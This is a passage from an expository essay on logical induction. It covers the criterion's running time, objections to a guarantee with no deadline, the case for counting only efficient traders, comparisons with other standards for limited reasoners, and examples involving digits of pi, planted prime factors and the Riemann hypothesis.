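A later result establishes the converse, that the prices of any logical inductor, whatever method produced them, are also the prices of some market in which all the efficient traders take part. Suppose another method prices the sentence above at 0.50. The optimist and the pessimist would together buy 0.075 of a share at that price, so we add a trader who sells that much, and 0.50 becomes the balancing price. With unlimited money, this extra trader could support any prices, however foolish. Its losses are the other traders' gains, so a finite budget is enough if those gains have an upper limit, which they do when none of those traders exploits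 the prices.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They also call it "abysmal", and the size of the search explains why. There are about 10³⁰ ways to price ten sentences to three decimal places, and for a trade that involves fifty sentences the market maker has to check each candidate against 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, which is more than 10¹⁵. Pricing can be hard outside logic too. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that it is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle) in a market where people bet on combinations of events.

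The same principle takes little computation when there is only one question and one betting rule. Vovk and colleagues turned a rule that bets against badly calibrated forecasts into a forecasting program, using the ten-step search. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the proportion of heads so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again over the next 1,000 ones, but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way. Logical induction takes an enormous amount of computation because it prices many sentences against every efficient trader.

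More computing power would not settle how many days to wait. For any logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1 (above 0.99, for instance, if the margin is 0.01). Suppose f were such a function, returning a day for every sentence and margin. Then one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a day, later than the one f returns for some margin, on which the price is still at least that margin below 1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, only the second succeeds, because the paper also proves that the sentence's price tends to a limit below 1. The two searches would therefore decide theoremhood,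 which no procedure can do in such a system.

A logical inductor presumably needs fewer days if it computes for longer each day, but the paper doesn't measure this tradeoff. A user also can't direct the algorithm to work on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

### Why the reasoner must outspend the traders

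No algorithm that meets the criterion can be efficient itself, at least when the axioms are strong enough to settle what the reasoner's program outputs, as those of Peano arithmetic are. The paper doesn't set out the argument, but it follows from the definitions. If an efficient algorithm could compute the reasoner's prices, an efficient trader could run the same algorithm. For the earlier example of a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, the trader could compute the price, work out whether the sentence is true, and place a flat order to buy or sell one share. A flat order doesn't vary with the price, so it satisfies the continuity requirement. By repeating this with later sentences, the trader would exploit the market.

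So every logical inductor of this kind needs more than polynomial time. The argument carries over to other trader classes, with some allowance for the trader's bookkeeping, so no reasoner can meet the criterion against traders who have as much computing time as it does. Whether this need for extra time undermines the criterion as a norm depends on why only efficient traders should count. It certainly limits how one can describe the result. *Math for AI safety* suggests that a "computationally bounded agent" could use logical induction to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before it finds a proof. The agent would be bounded, but it would need more than polynomial time.

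The size of the gap depends partly on how one counts days. An online post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, considers an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on days 2^(2ⁿ), which are days 4, 16, 256 and so on. The post proves that these prices, renumbered as days 1, 2, 3 and so on, are safe even from traders who may take exponential time, because a polynomial in 2^(2ⁿ) eventually exceeds any exponential bound of this kind in n. The stronger guarantee requires a longer wait, since the fifth day in the new numbering is day 4,294,967,296 in the old one.

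Bounded oracle induction, a later variant, appears to narrow the gap much further. It gives the reasoner and the traders access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a program has more than a given chance of outputting 1, even if that program also uses the oracle. When the chance exactly equals the given number, the oracle may answer at random. The reasoner picks a trader and a budget at random, gets from the trader a condition that the true sequence of facts should meet, and makes predictions from its own distribution, assuming the condition holds. If traders may run for f steps and the reasoner considers sequences of length l, the oracle has to handle programs of roughly l × f + f log f steps when f is large, only modestly more than the traders use. But the oracle finds the stable prices, and simulating it on a real computer would presumably require most of the computation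 it saves.

### Objections to a guarantee with no deadline

Critics object that the criterion is too easy to satisfy. On any given day, only finitely many traders have joined the firm. If the algorithm were altered to stop adding traders after some astronomically large number, it would no longer meet the criterion, but its prices would stay the same for longer than anyone could live. Meeting the criterion therefore implies nothing about how good the prices are on any particular day. The critics compare it to looking for the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close to the root as one likes but is a poor method.

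Defenders reply that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit, and that showing the standard can be met at all was worth doing. They also argue that it is unreasonable to demand a single deadline for all traders. A trader's program can contain a long list of answers to hard questions, so on any day, however late, some trader has enough answers to make a large profit. A more reasonable demand is a limit on each trader's winnings that depends on its starting weight, such as the 3 × 2^(k+b) above. A single efficient trader can also enforce many constraints, such as consistency among a growing set of sentences.

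The defenders are right about the algorithm, but their argument doesn't support the criterion itself. The limit on winnings is useful only for traders near the top of the list, and the criterion doesn't specify which traders those should be. An algorithm that puts simple strategies first could learn simple patterns fairly soon, but one that starts with a trillion useless strategies would also meet the criterion. By the end of one long exchange, critic and defender largely agreed that good performance in a finite time would have to come from a sensible ordering.

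Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing whether a practical version could work by choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They did not run the experiment. One researcher who works with logical induction doubts that a practical algorithm would look much like it, because fixed points are so hard to find when one can assume only continuity.

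## The argument for counting only efficient traders

The fact that a reasoner can satisfy the criterion doesn't explain why it should. Garrabrant and colleagues need a reason to fault a reasoner for losing to fast traders but not for losing to slow ones. Garrabrant and colleagues never set this reason out premise by premise, but it seems to run like this:

1. Whoever gives a claim a probability must regard that probability as a fair price for a ticket on the claim.
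2. If a limited computation can produce a strategy that wins without limit at bounded risk, the reasoner has missed a pattern it could have used.
3. If no limited computation can produce a strategy, the strategy's existence shows no fault in the reasoner.

If all this is right, only efficient strategies should count. The claim about missed patterns is the closest to the paper's own words. If a polynomial-time method finds a pattern in logic that the prices never come to reflect, a clever trader can use the pattern to make money, so unexploitable prices must come to reflect every pattern that such a method finds. Excusing losses to slow strategies answers the objection about a bookmaker who knows more logic than the reasoner, an objection Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells.

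### Losing bets and bad beliefs

Losing money does not obviously show a fault in someone's beliefs, since a gambler with good beliefs can lose and a hermit with terrible ones may never bet. Ramsey replied that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that was already there. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* makes this more exact by counting people as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. This follows the standard definition in logic, on which sentences are inconsistent if no reinterpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Someone who buys bets on both A and not-A at 0.60 each loses money whatever A means, so the fault is in the prices.

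Mahtani's definition also seems to allow a price of 0.10 on a digit of pi, because if "pi" named some other number, buying the ticket on the right digit might lose. But by the same reasoning it allows a price of 0.50 on "1+1=2", even long after someone has published a proof, because "2" could have named something else. The definition is also too strict about some logical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two versions of the axiom about certainties, one requiring probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic and the other for every logical truth. Even the weaker version covers formulas with thousands of variables that no known method could check in a lifetime. Mahtani's account explains why a Dutch book reveals a fault, but it separates faults from innocent ignorance by the form of the sentences, not by how hard the problem is.

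Ramsey's reply also works less well for exploitation than for a Dutch book. All the bets in a Dutch book use one day's prices. An exploiting trader can buy A at 0.40 on Monday and sell it at 0.60 on Tuesday, and a reasoner that changed its mind overnight hasn't contradicted itself. Mahtani accepts a similar limit. On this reading, the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms succeed, but the one for Reflection (roughly, the principle that people should defer to their own future probabilities) fails. If a price swings between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, the trader gains 0.20 on each round trip, yet no single day's prices need be inconsistent. The reasoner can't complain about any one trade, because it considered the price fair at the time. Its fault is that it never settles down and misses the pattern in its own prices.

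Some sentences may have no fair price. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a reasoner who can see its prices knows that any price it posts for that sentence is wrong. A price of 50 cents looks fair only because the continuity rule prevents traders from distinguishing sharply between prices just below 50 cents and prices at or just above it.

### Whether the reasoner could have found the strategy

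Suppose a reasoner can run n² steps on day n, while a trader can run n¹⁰. On day 100 the reasoner has 10,000 steps and the trader has 10²⁰. Both limits are polynomial, so the trader counts as efficient, but the reasoner could not have found what the trader found. Losing to this trader, like losing to a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of pi, shows a lack of computing time. The claim about missed patterns is therefore false if "limited" means "polynomial" and the reasoner also runs in polynomial time.

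The argument is more plausible for a reasoner with more than polynomial time, which any logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic must have. Such a reasoner can eventually run any given efficient trader. But people and working computer programs aren't reasoners of that kind, so the argument needs a class of traders that fits the reasoner's own computational limits.

A related theory suggests that a reasoner's computing time need grow only slightly faster than that of the hypotheses it must consider. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent who makes a series of decisions and must take seriously every hypothesis in some class about how to choose. They prove that if each hypothesis may use computing time of order g(t) in round t, an agent can meet their criterion in time of order g(t) × q(t), where q may grow as slowly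 as one likes. For example, q(t) could be ln(ln t), which is still below 4 when t is a trillion.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, the agent needs the extra factor. If the agent needed no more time than the hypotheses, one hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent wasn't going to choose, and promise slightly more than the agent expected to get. The agent would never try that option in those rounds, so it could never show that the promise was false. These theorems concern choices rather than prices, and they don't automatically apply to logical inductors. Still, they make it reasonable to judge a reasoner against strategies that take only slightly less computation than its own thinking.

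A reasoner may have time to run a strategy without knowing which strategy to run, and an efficient trader counts even if nobody ever thinks of it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit of pi better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Suppose a very fast method exists but no mathematician ever discovers it. A reasoner who on each day n gives a probability of 0.50 to "the 2ⁿth binary digit of pi is 1" would then be exploitable, though it's hard to say what the reasoner should have done differently on any particular day.

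I think the paper's best defence is that a trader's profit must be unlimited to count as exploitation. A trader whose program contains a table of a thousand correct digits can win only a thousand bets with it, so lucky or stolen answers never amount to exploitation. To win for ever, a single finite program must keep being right about new cases. A reasoner who tried out every program in turn would eventually find that program and see its record. This defence shifts the criticism to how the reasoner learns, and that fault may not show in any price it has posted.

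"Sooner or later" is still a weak demand, because the criterion sets no deadline. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical inductors puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task.

### Inconsistencies that nobody can find

Suppose a number several thousand digits long is the product of two large primes, and nobody could factor it before the sun burns out. A reasoner gives a probability of 0.25 to the claim that the smaller prime ends in 3, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 on such a claim is open to a classical Dutch book, but no one will ever find this one except by luck.

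One can hold that the price is defective even though the reasoner is blameless. A bridge can have a hidden crack even if its engineer made every possible inspection and isn't to blame. Likewise, logicians would call a set of axioms inconsistent even if the shortest proof of a contradiction were too long for any computer to store, and they wouldn't be criticising whoever wrote the axioms. Pettigrew's ideal agents, who have no limits on computation, would avoid such defects. It seems a little too convenient to say that a price has no defect just because nobody can find one.

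But the reasoner cannot act on this kind of defect. Suppose it faces many numbers like N, and a quarter of the smaller primes end in 3. If it prices every such claim at 0.25, its average squared error is 0.1875. If it prices them all at 0, it gives the coherent answer three times in four, but its average squared error rises to 0.25. A reasoner that doesn't know the factors therefore makes its beliefs less accurate by reducing their incoherence in this way.

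So a reasoner isn't to blame for being exploitable by slow strategies, but it's doubtful that this makes its beliefs free of defects. This is less damaging to the criterion than it may sound. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as capturing part of what good reasoning is, so they don't need to show that an undetectable inconsistency is harmless.

A reasoner can also lose the excuse that a problem is too hard. Factoring N may be hopeless, but if someone writes down the two primes, a laptop can multiply them in a moment. A reasoner who has seen the multiplication and still posts 0.25 has an ordinary inconsistency that can be found, though a single lapse of this kind would not violate the criterion.

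### What follows from the criterion

The paper's second argument doesn't depend on what the reasoner could have known. Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 properties that earlier writers wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They design the criterion to secure just two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Ten more follow from the criterion, including good calibration and not being certain without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how many attractive properties of ordinary probability follow from the ban on Dutch books.

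This is arguably the better argument. It shows that a reasoner that efficient traders can't exploit must behave sensibly in many ways, although some of the ten properties hold only in the limit. It gives no reason to define efficiency as polynomial time in particular. The criterion also doesn't guarantee every property on the list. For example, it doesn't guarantee that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, with no exceptions, will approach certainty about it. No computable method can have that property and also be coherent in the limit, so its absence isn't an objection to using traders.

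If the case for counting only efficient traders rests partly on the consequences of doing so, other standards for limited reasoners should also be judged partly by their consequences. Most of the disagreements described below between those standards and the trader standard are inferred from the definitions and are not discussed in the proposals themselves.

### Binding the reasoner only to inferences already made

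Good, in 1950, and Hacking, in 1967, relaxed coherence so that a reasoner has to respect the fact that A implies B only after making the inference. The reasoner is coherent today if today's prices fit the logical relations it has noticed so far. We can therefore tell whether a reasoner is coherent on a particular day, which the trader standard doesn't allow.

The drawback, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, is that the rule leaves open what probabilities to assign before the proof arrives. In one of their examples, a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists, and the only way to confirm any one case is to run the program. Suppose a reasoner gives each new case a probability of 0.50, even after seeing a million cases confirmed. It has ignored no inference it has made, so it satisfies the older rule, but a trader who buys each new case and waits for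 the confirmation profits without limit.

Someone can also violate Hacking's rule without violating the trader standard, for example by pricing A above B for one afternoon after proving that A implies B.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) treat incoherence about mathematics as a matter of degree. The natural measure is how much a trader can be sure to win relative to the size of the bets. With a limit of one share in total, a trader can be sure of winning 0.01 from a reasoner who prices A and not-A at 0.51 each, and 0.90 from one who prices each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi at 0.10. By this measure, the second reasoner is 90 times more incoherent, although the first has made the mistake that a minute's thought would fix. If both carry on this way with new questions every day, and efficient traders can't predict the digits, only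 the first reasoner fails the trader standard.

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares three types of incoherence measure. The first looks for coherent subsets of the probabilities, the second measures the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets, and the third measures the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Staffel favours one measure of loss and a distance measure that corresponds to it. In later work, Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that moving towards coherence is worthwhile even for people who will never reach it, because some such moves are certain to improve accuracy and also reduce the guaranteed loss.

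If the reasoner lowers the prices of A and not-A from 0.60 each to 0.55 each, the sure loss on the pair drops from 0.20 to 0.10, and the total squared error drops from 0.52 to 0.505 whichever claim is true. Moving prices closer to coherence is good advice when the reasoner can tell which way to move them. For the digit of pi, the nearest coherent prices are 1 for the right value and 0 for the other nine, so a reasoner would have to know the digit to move towards them. A reasoner can follow the advice in roughly the cases where a limited computation could have found the fault anyway.

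*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) raises a different problem, that updating by Bayes' rule can leave an incoherent person less coherent than before. For example, someone gives a probability of 0.06 to "it rains and the match goes ahead", 0.06 to "it rains and the match doesn't go ahead", and 0.10 to "it rains". The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.02 too high. Then it rains. Dividing by 0.10, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 0.60 for the match going ahead and 0.60 for it not going ahead. These should add up to 1, but their sum is 0.20 too high. The error is now ten times as large, so how coherent the person looks depends partly on which evidence happened to arrive.

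The trader standard avoids that problem by not ranking single days, but this has its own drawback. One reasoner's prices for A and not-A might always add up to 1.001, while another's add up to 1.20 for a thousand days and to exactly 1 from then on. On day 500 the first reasoner is much closer to coherence, but it is exploitable and the second, on these two claims, is not. Anyone who had to choose one of them to rely on that day would want Staffel's measure.

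### Relaxing coherence to a fixed degree

Another approach tests the reasoner's probabilities for consistency only on polynomials of limited degree. The algorithms researchers Boaz Barak and David Steurer suggest that "pseudodistributions" can represent the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. A pseudodistribution of degree d assigns an average value to each polynomial of degree at most d in some set of variables. These averages must add up as ordinary averages do, and the square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2 must have a nonnegative average. Actual probability distributions meet these requirements at every degree. Raising d excludes more pseudodistributions that don't match any actual distribution, but checking the requirements then takes more computation.

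Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each vote for or against a proposal, and write their votes as a, b and c, where +1 means for and −1 means against. At most two of the three pairs of people can disagree, so coherent probabilities for the three disagreements can't total more than 2. At degree 2, the relevant requirement is that the average of

(a + b + c)² = 3 + 2(ab + bc + ca)

isn't negative. This lets the averages of ab, bc and ca be as low as −0.5 each. Two people disagree when the product of their votes is −1, so each disagreement then gets a probability of 0.75, and the total is 2.25.

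These beliefs are acceptable at degree 2, even though a trader can sell the three tickets for 2.25, pay out at most 2, and keep at least 0.25. Each disagreement combines votes using only "and", "or" and "not", so no plausible world makes all three true, and the trader can repeat the sale every day without risk. The requirement rules these beliefs out at degree 4. Degree is a more finely graded standard than "polynomial or not", and one can apply it to a single set of beliefs on a single day, but a low degree allows obvious mistakes.

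### Judging the reasoner by its decisions

In each round, the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues study choose from a set of options, estimate their reward, and receive a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires the agent to test any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the total reward it received on those tests, minus the total the hypothesis promised on them, falls without limit as the rounds go on.

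In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent chooses in each round t between a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, and a payment equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to take the digit when x is below 0.50 and the sure payment when x is above 0.50. It isn't required to do this from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell people at what odds to bet with their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture.

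The theory also handles choices where an agent cannot consistently know what every option is worth. Suppose one option pays 0.50 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the certain payment and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The agents in this theory learn to almost always take the certain payment.

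The criterion protects average reward, which is where it differs from the trader standard. Suppose that in every round the agent can decline a package of bets and receive 0.50, or accept it and receive 0.30, because the package is a Dutch book that costs 0.20. One simple hypothesis always recommends accepting and promises 0.90. The agent can't expect 0.90 without overestimating its reward, so it has to keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the criterion allows that only if it accepts the package infinitely many times. It might accept in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its average loss then approaches zero, but its total loss grows without limit, and the seller takes no risk. An agent that satisfies the criterion in this case must therefore keep losing money to the same Dutch book forever. Oesterheld and colleagues claim protection from Dutch books only in the limit, and list as an open question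 whether a modified criterion would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

An older standard judges a program as a whole, without requiring it to learn. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian look for the program that does best among all those a given machine can run. They trace part of the idea to Good, who by 1971 was separating perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which applies to deciding how to think. Suppose a quiz machine has one second per question, and checking whether two of its answers are consistent would lose it more points than it gained. Its best program might price both A and not-A at 0.60 indefinitely. That program would be optimal for its machine, but a trivial trader could exploit it. A logical inductor that posted nonsense for its first trillion days would still be unexploitable by efficient traders,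 but it would not be optimal for its machine.

Optimality seems the more sensible standard for a machine with a known task and deadline, but someone still has to find the best program. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, this moves the hard decision from the agent to its designer, for whom it is usually hard as well.

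## What the criterion forgives and forbids in beliefs about mathematics

In many of their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a reasoner's prices have some lasting fault, describe an efficient trader that would profit from it without limit, and conclude that no logical inductor has that fault. Each of these proofs therefore shows that the criterion forbids a particular kind of mistake.

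Some of these traders depend on facts that no program can compute in general, such as when a price has come close enough to its limit for the trader to start trading. The criterion still counts them because it covers every efficient trader, including the one whose program happens to contain the right day to start.

### Prices that never settle

A trader can profit forever from a conjecture whose price keeps dropping below 0.40 and climbing above 0.60, but it has to limit the size of its bets. If it buys ten times as many shares in each dip as in the last, its possible losses grow without limit, so its profits don't count as exploitation.

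The trader in the proof never holds more than one share in a sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture. It starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and owns a full share by 0.40. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold everything by 0.60. It gains at least 0.10 on each round trip and never has as much as half a dollar at risk, whether or not the conjecture is true. A mathematician may change their mind about the conjecture a thousand times, but if the price kept swinging across this range forever, the trader's profit would grow without bound, which the criterion forbids. So the price of every sentence must approach a limit, even if the axioms never settle the sentence.

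The limits must also be coherent. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for coherence: theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the axioms rule out both being true. A trader can profit from any lasting violation. Suppose the prices of A, B and "A or B" approach 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60. Once the announcements exclude "A and B", the trader can sell a share of "A or B" and buy one share each of A and B every day, gaining about 0.10 a day in every plausible world.

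A reasoner can easily price every theorem correctly in the limit. It could price each sentence at 0 until the deductive process announces it and at 1 from then on. Pricing theorems sensibly before anyone has proved them is harder.

### Endless lists of theorems

A trader can bet repeatedly on a fixed sentence, but many mathematical claims come in families, and some families are easy to write down but hard to prove. If a sequence of sentences is efficiently computable and every sentence in it is a theorem, then a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. Their main example is the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. They compare the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

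Suppose a reasoner prices each new sentence on such a list at 0.90. The trader buys one share, waits for the deductive process to settle it, and then buys a share of that day's sentence. The trader gains 0.10 each time and never has more than 0.90 at risk. Checking whether a share is settled may take longer than the trader's time limit allows, so the trader runs the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats the bet as open until the check succeeds.

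This trader may profit very slowly. Suppose the first proof appears on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100 and so on. The trader buys the second sentence on day 2 and collects on day 10, then buys the tenth sentence and collects on day 1,000,000,000. After 2.7 million years it has made 0.20. Its gains still have no upper limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit sooner, but their guarantee that a logical inductor learns such a list "in a timely manner" sets no date by which the learning must begin.

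The same kind of argument applies to relations between claims. Suppose that each day the reasoner prices the ten possible values of a new remote digit of pi at 0.12 each, for a total of 1.20. A trader can sell one share of each value, pay out 1 when the digit is announced, and keep 0.20. It can repeat this forever without predicting any digit. So if a program can efficiently list groups of claims in which exactly one claim is true, the total price of each group must approach 1 over time.

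Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any linear relation that a program can list efficiently. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices must eventually total about 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. If one claim always implies another, the first claim's price must not stay above the second's by any fixed margin.

### Factors that the trader has planted

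Provability induction also settles a case the paper doesn't discuss. The reasoner who gave a probability of 0.25 to "the smaller prime factor of this number ends in 3" seemed blameless, because nobody could factor the number. Now suppose that on day n a trader finds two n-digit primes by a fixed rule, multiplies them to make the number, and buys a share in the true claim about the last digit of the smaller one. If the reasoner charges 0.25, the trader makes 0.75 on every number. The reasoner can't work out the answer from the number alone if factoring is as hard as it seems.

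The trader counts only if its rule can be computed efficiently. A program can quickly test whether a number is prime, and if primes are spaced as number theorists expect, a search upwards from an n-digit starting point should soon find one. In that case the trader's claims form an efficiently computable list of theorems, and their prices must approach 1. A reasoner that prices them at 0.25 forever is exploitable.

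This is fairer than it may look. The trader resembles the bookmaker who peeked at the coin, but it relies on a fixed rule, which a reasoner can find by trying out rules and comparing them with the record. A bookmaker who had lost a thousand of these bets in a row to one customer would stop offering odds of three to one, even without learning to factor numbers. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the traders who sell these claims for too little go bankrupt and can no longer hold the price down.

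If the trader chose its primes by rolling dice, no finite program would generate the list, so the trader would not be efficiently computable and the reasoner could keep charging 0.25. On any given day there are also rules the reasoner hasn't yet learned, and a trader who uses one of them can still win a limited amount.

### Digits that nobody can predict

The criterion allows a price of 0.10 on "this digit of pi is a 7" until the announcements settle the digit. For an endless list of digits that are hard to compute, it forbids prices that stay away from 0.10.

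Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the nth of these digits by day n. They call a list of claims pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient rule can pick out an endless selection in which the proportion of true claims differs from p. The rule may use the market's prices, as a trader does, but must depend on them continuously. If the claims "the nth digit is a 7" are pseudorandom with frequency 0.10, the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 0.10.

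Suppose the reasoner charges 0.05 instead. A trader who buys a thousand of these shares pays 50 and collects about 100. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Because the claims are pseudorandom, the days the trader picks can't be unlucky in the long run, so its profits grow without bound. This result assumes that no fast method can guess the digits better than chance.

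This reverses the classical test, which favors unjustified certainty. Someone who picks a value for each digit at random and claims certainty prices the other nine values at 0, so a trader can take free shares in them every day. The trader can't lose, and about one share in ten pays a dollar. A reasoner who keeps doing this fails the criterion, while one who prices every value at 0.10 passes.

A reasoner can price claims well and still look badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the claims come true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each claim at 0.50. If the seventh cluster turns out true, a million claims in a row are true, and so are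 at least 90 percent of all the claims so far. The 0.50 prices then look far too low, but no efficient trader can exploit them, because betting on whole clusters means risking ever larger sums on single digits.

The criterion forbids a persistent bias when feedback arrives in time. Suppose a reasoner prices each claim in a list at 0.80, only 60 percent of them are true, and a fast program can determine whether each one is true before the reasoner prices the next. A trader can sell the claims and gain an average of 0.20 per claim, so the reasoner must correct the bias.

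### Any finite number of errors

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is changed to 0, including the price of "1+1=2".

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered prices. We build a second trader to bet against the original prices, using the first trader's formulas but replacing each reference to a price from an altered day with the altered price as a constant, so it behaves as if the alterations had happened. From some day on, both traders make the same trades at the same prices, so their net worths can differ only by a fixed amount. If the first trader has unlimited gains and limited losses, so does the second. But no efficient trader exploits the original prices, so none exploits the altered ones.

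No finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion, because the criterion applies to a method for setting prices forever. A reasoner that has made mistakes so far might behave perfectly from tomorrow, and a flawless record doesn't rule out later failures. The same difficulty arises with forecasts about the world.

A reasoner can make any finite number of pricing mistakes and still meet the criterion, but it fails if it keeps repeating the same exploitable mistake forever, however rarely. Suppose one reasoner prices both A and not-A at 0.60 every day for a trillion days and never again, while another does so only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A trader who sells one share of each whenever this happens makes 0.20 each time. The first reasoner can still pass because these losses end. The second has made the mistake only 40 times by day one trillion, but it fails because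 its total loss grows without limit.

### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

In 2016 a price of 0.95 on the Riemann hypothesis failed the classical test. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that same day that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

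Applying the criterion to this case takes a few steps that aren't in the paper. Let the deductive process be a public database of machine-checked proofs, and suppose a reasoner had priced the Riemann hypothesis at 0.95 dollars every day since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. A trader who bought one share a day would have been about 3,050 dollars ahead when the proof appeared. That gain is finite, so the price was permissible. If the reasoner keeps charging 0.95 dollars forever after the proof appears, the trader keeps gaining 0.05 dollars a day without limit, and the reasoner fails the criterion.

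The reasoner could wait another century before correcting the price and still meet the criterion, but once it starts, it can't do so too slowly. If it charges 1 − 1/n on day n, the price approaches 1, but a trader who buys n shares on day n gains a dollar each day.

The definition also treats announcements as final. A reasoner who forever priced an announced theorem at 0.999, suspecting that the software might have a bug, would lose without limit. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed that suspicion by running several independent checkers. Two of these have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

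Before the proof, a price of 0.05 was permissible too, so "permissible" means very little here. The criterion does not reward weighing the evidence well on a single question. It is stricter about the hypothesis's many particular consequences. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never finds a counterexample. For each n, "the search finds no counterexample among the first 2ⁿ numbers" is a theorem, and a program can write down each such claim quickly. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 1, whether or not anyone announces a general proof.

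A logical inductor can come to believe every particular case of a general claim without becoming certain of the claim itself. Garrabrant and colleagues show this for the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit.

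### Unlimited profit in a single world

That last result depends on the fact that the definition requires unlimited gains only in some plausible worlds, which matters for sentences that the axioms never settle. The other results don't depend on this, because the traders that exploit oscillation, lasting incoherence, doubt about listed theorems and wrong frequencies all profit in every plausible world.

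The criterion doesn't allow the price of an unsettled sentence to tend to 0 or 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 0.50, another below 0.25, another below 0.125, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. The announcements never exclude the worlds where the sentence is true, and in those worlds the trader's gains would have no limit. A similar trader who sells shares prevents the price from tending to 1.

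This clause seems a sensible protection against dogmatism, but it also rules out every fixed list of prices, including coherent ones. The example of the trader who kept betting on heads showed this for a fair coin. The argument extends to any coherent prices for an endless series of coin tosses. After any run of results, one of the two possible continuations costs at most half as much as the run, so along some infinite sequence of results, the price of the run so far at least halves with every toss.

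The trader doesn't need to know which sequence that is, because it goes through all the finite runs, one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what they cost and spends the dollar on shares in the next run, so it is never down by more than a dollar. In the world where the tosses follow the cheap sequence, it is down a dollar on most days, but whenever it holds the right run of m tosses, it is ahead by at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars. In Peano arithmetic, unsettled sentences can take the place of the coin tosses.

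The same trader exploits a reasoner that posts a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day. The inductor itself satisfies the criterion because its prices keep changing, so the trader can't count on reselling for what it paid.

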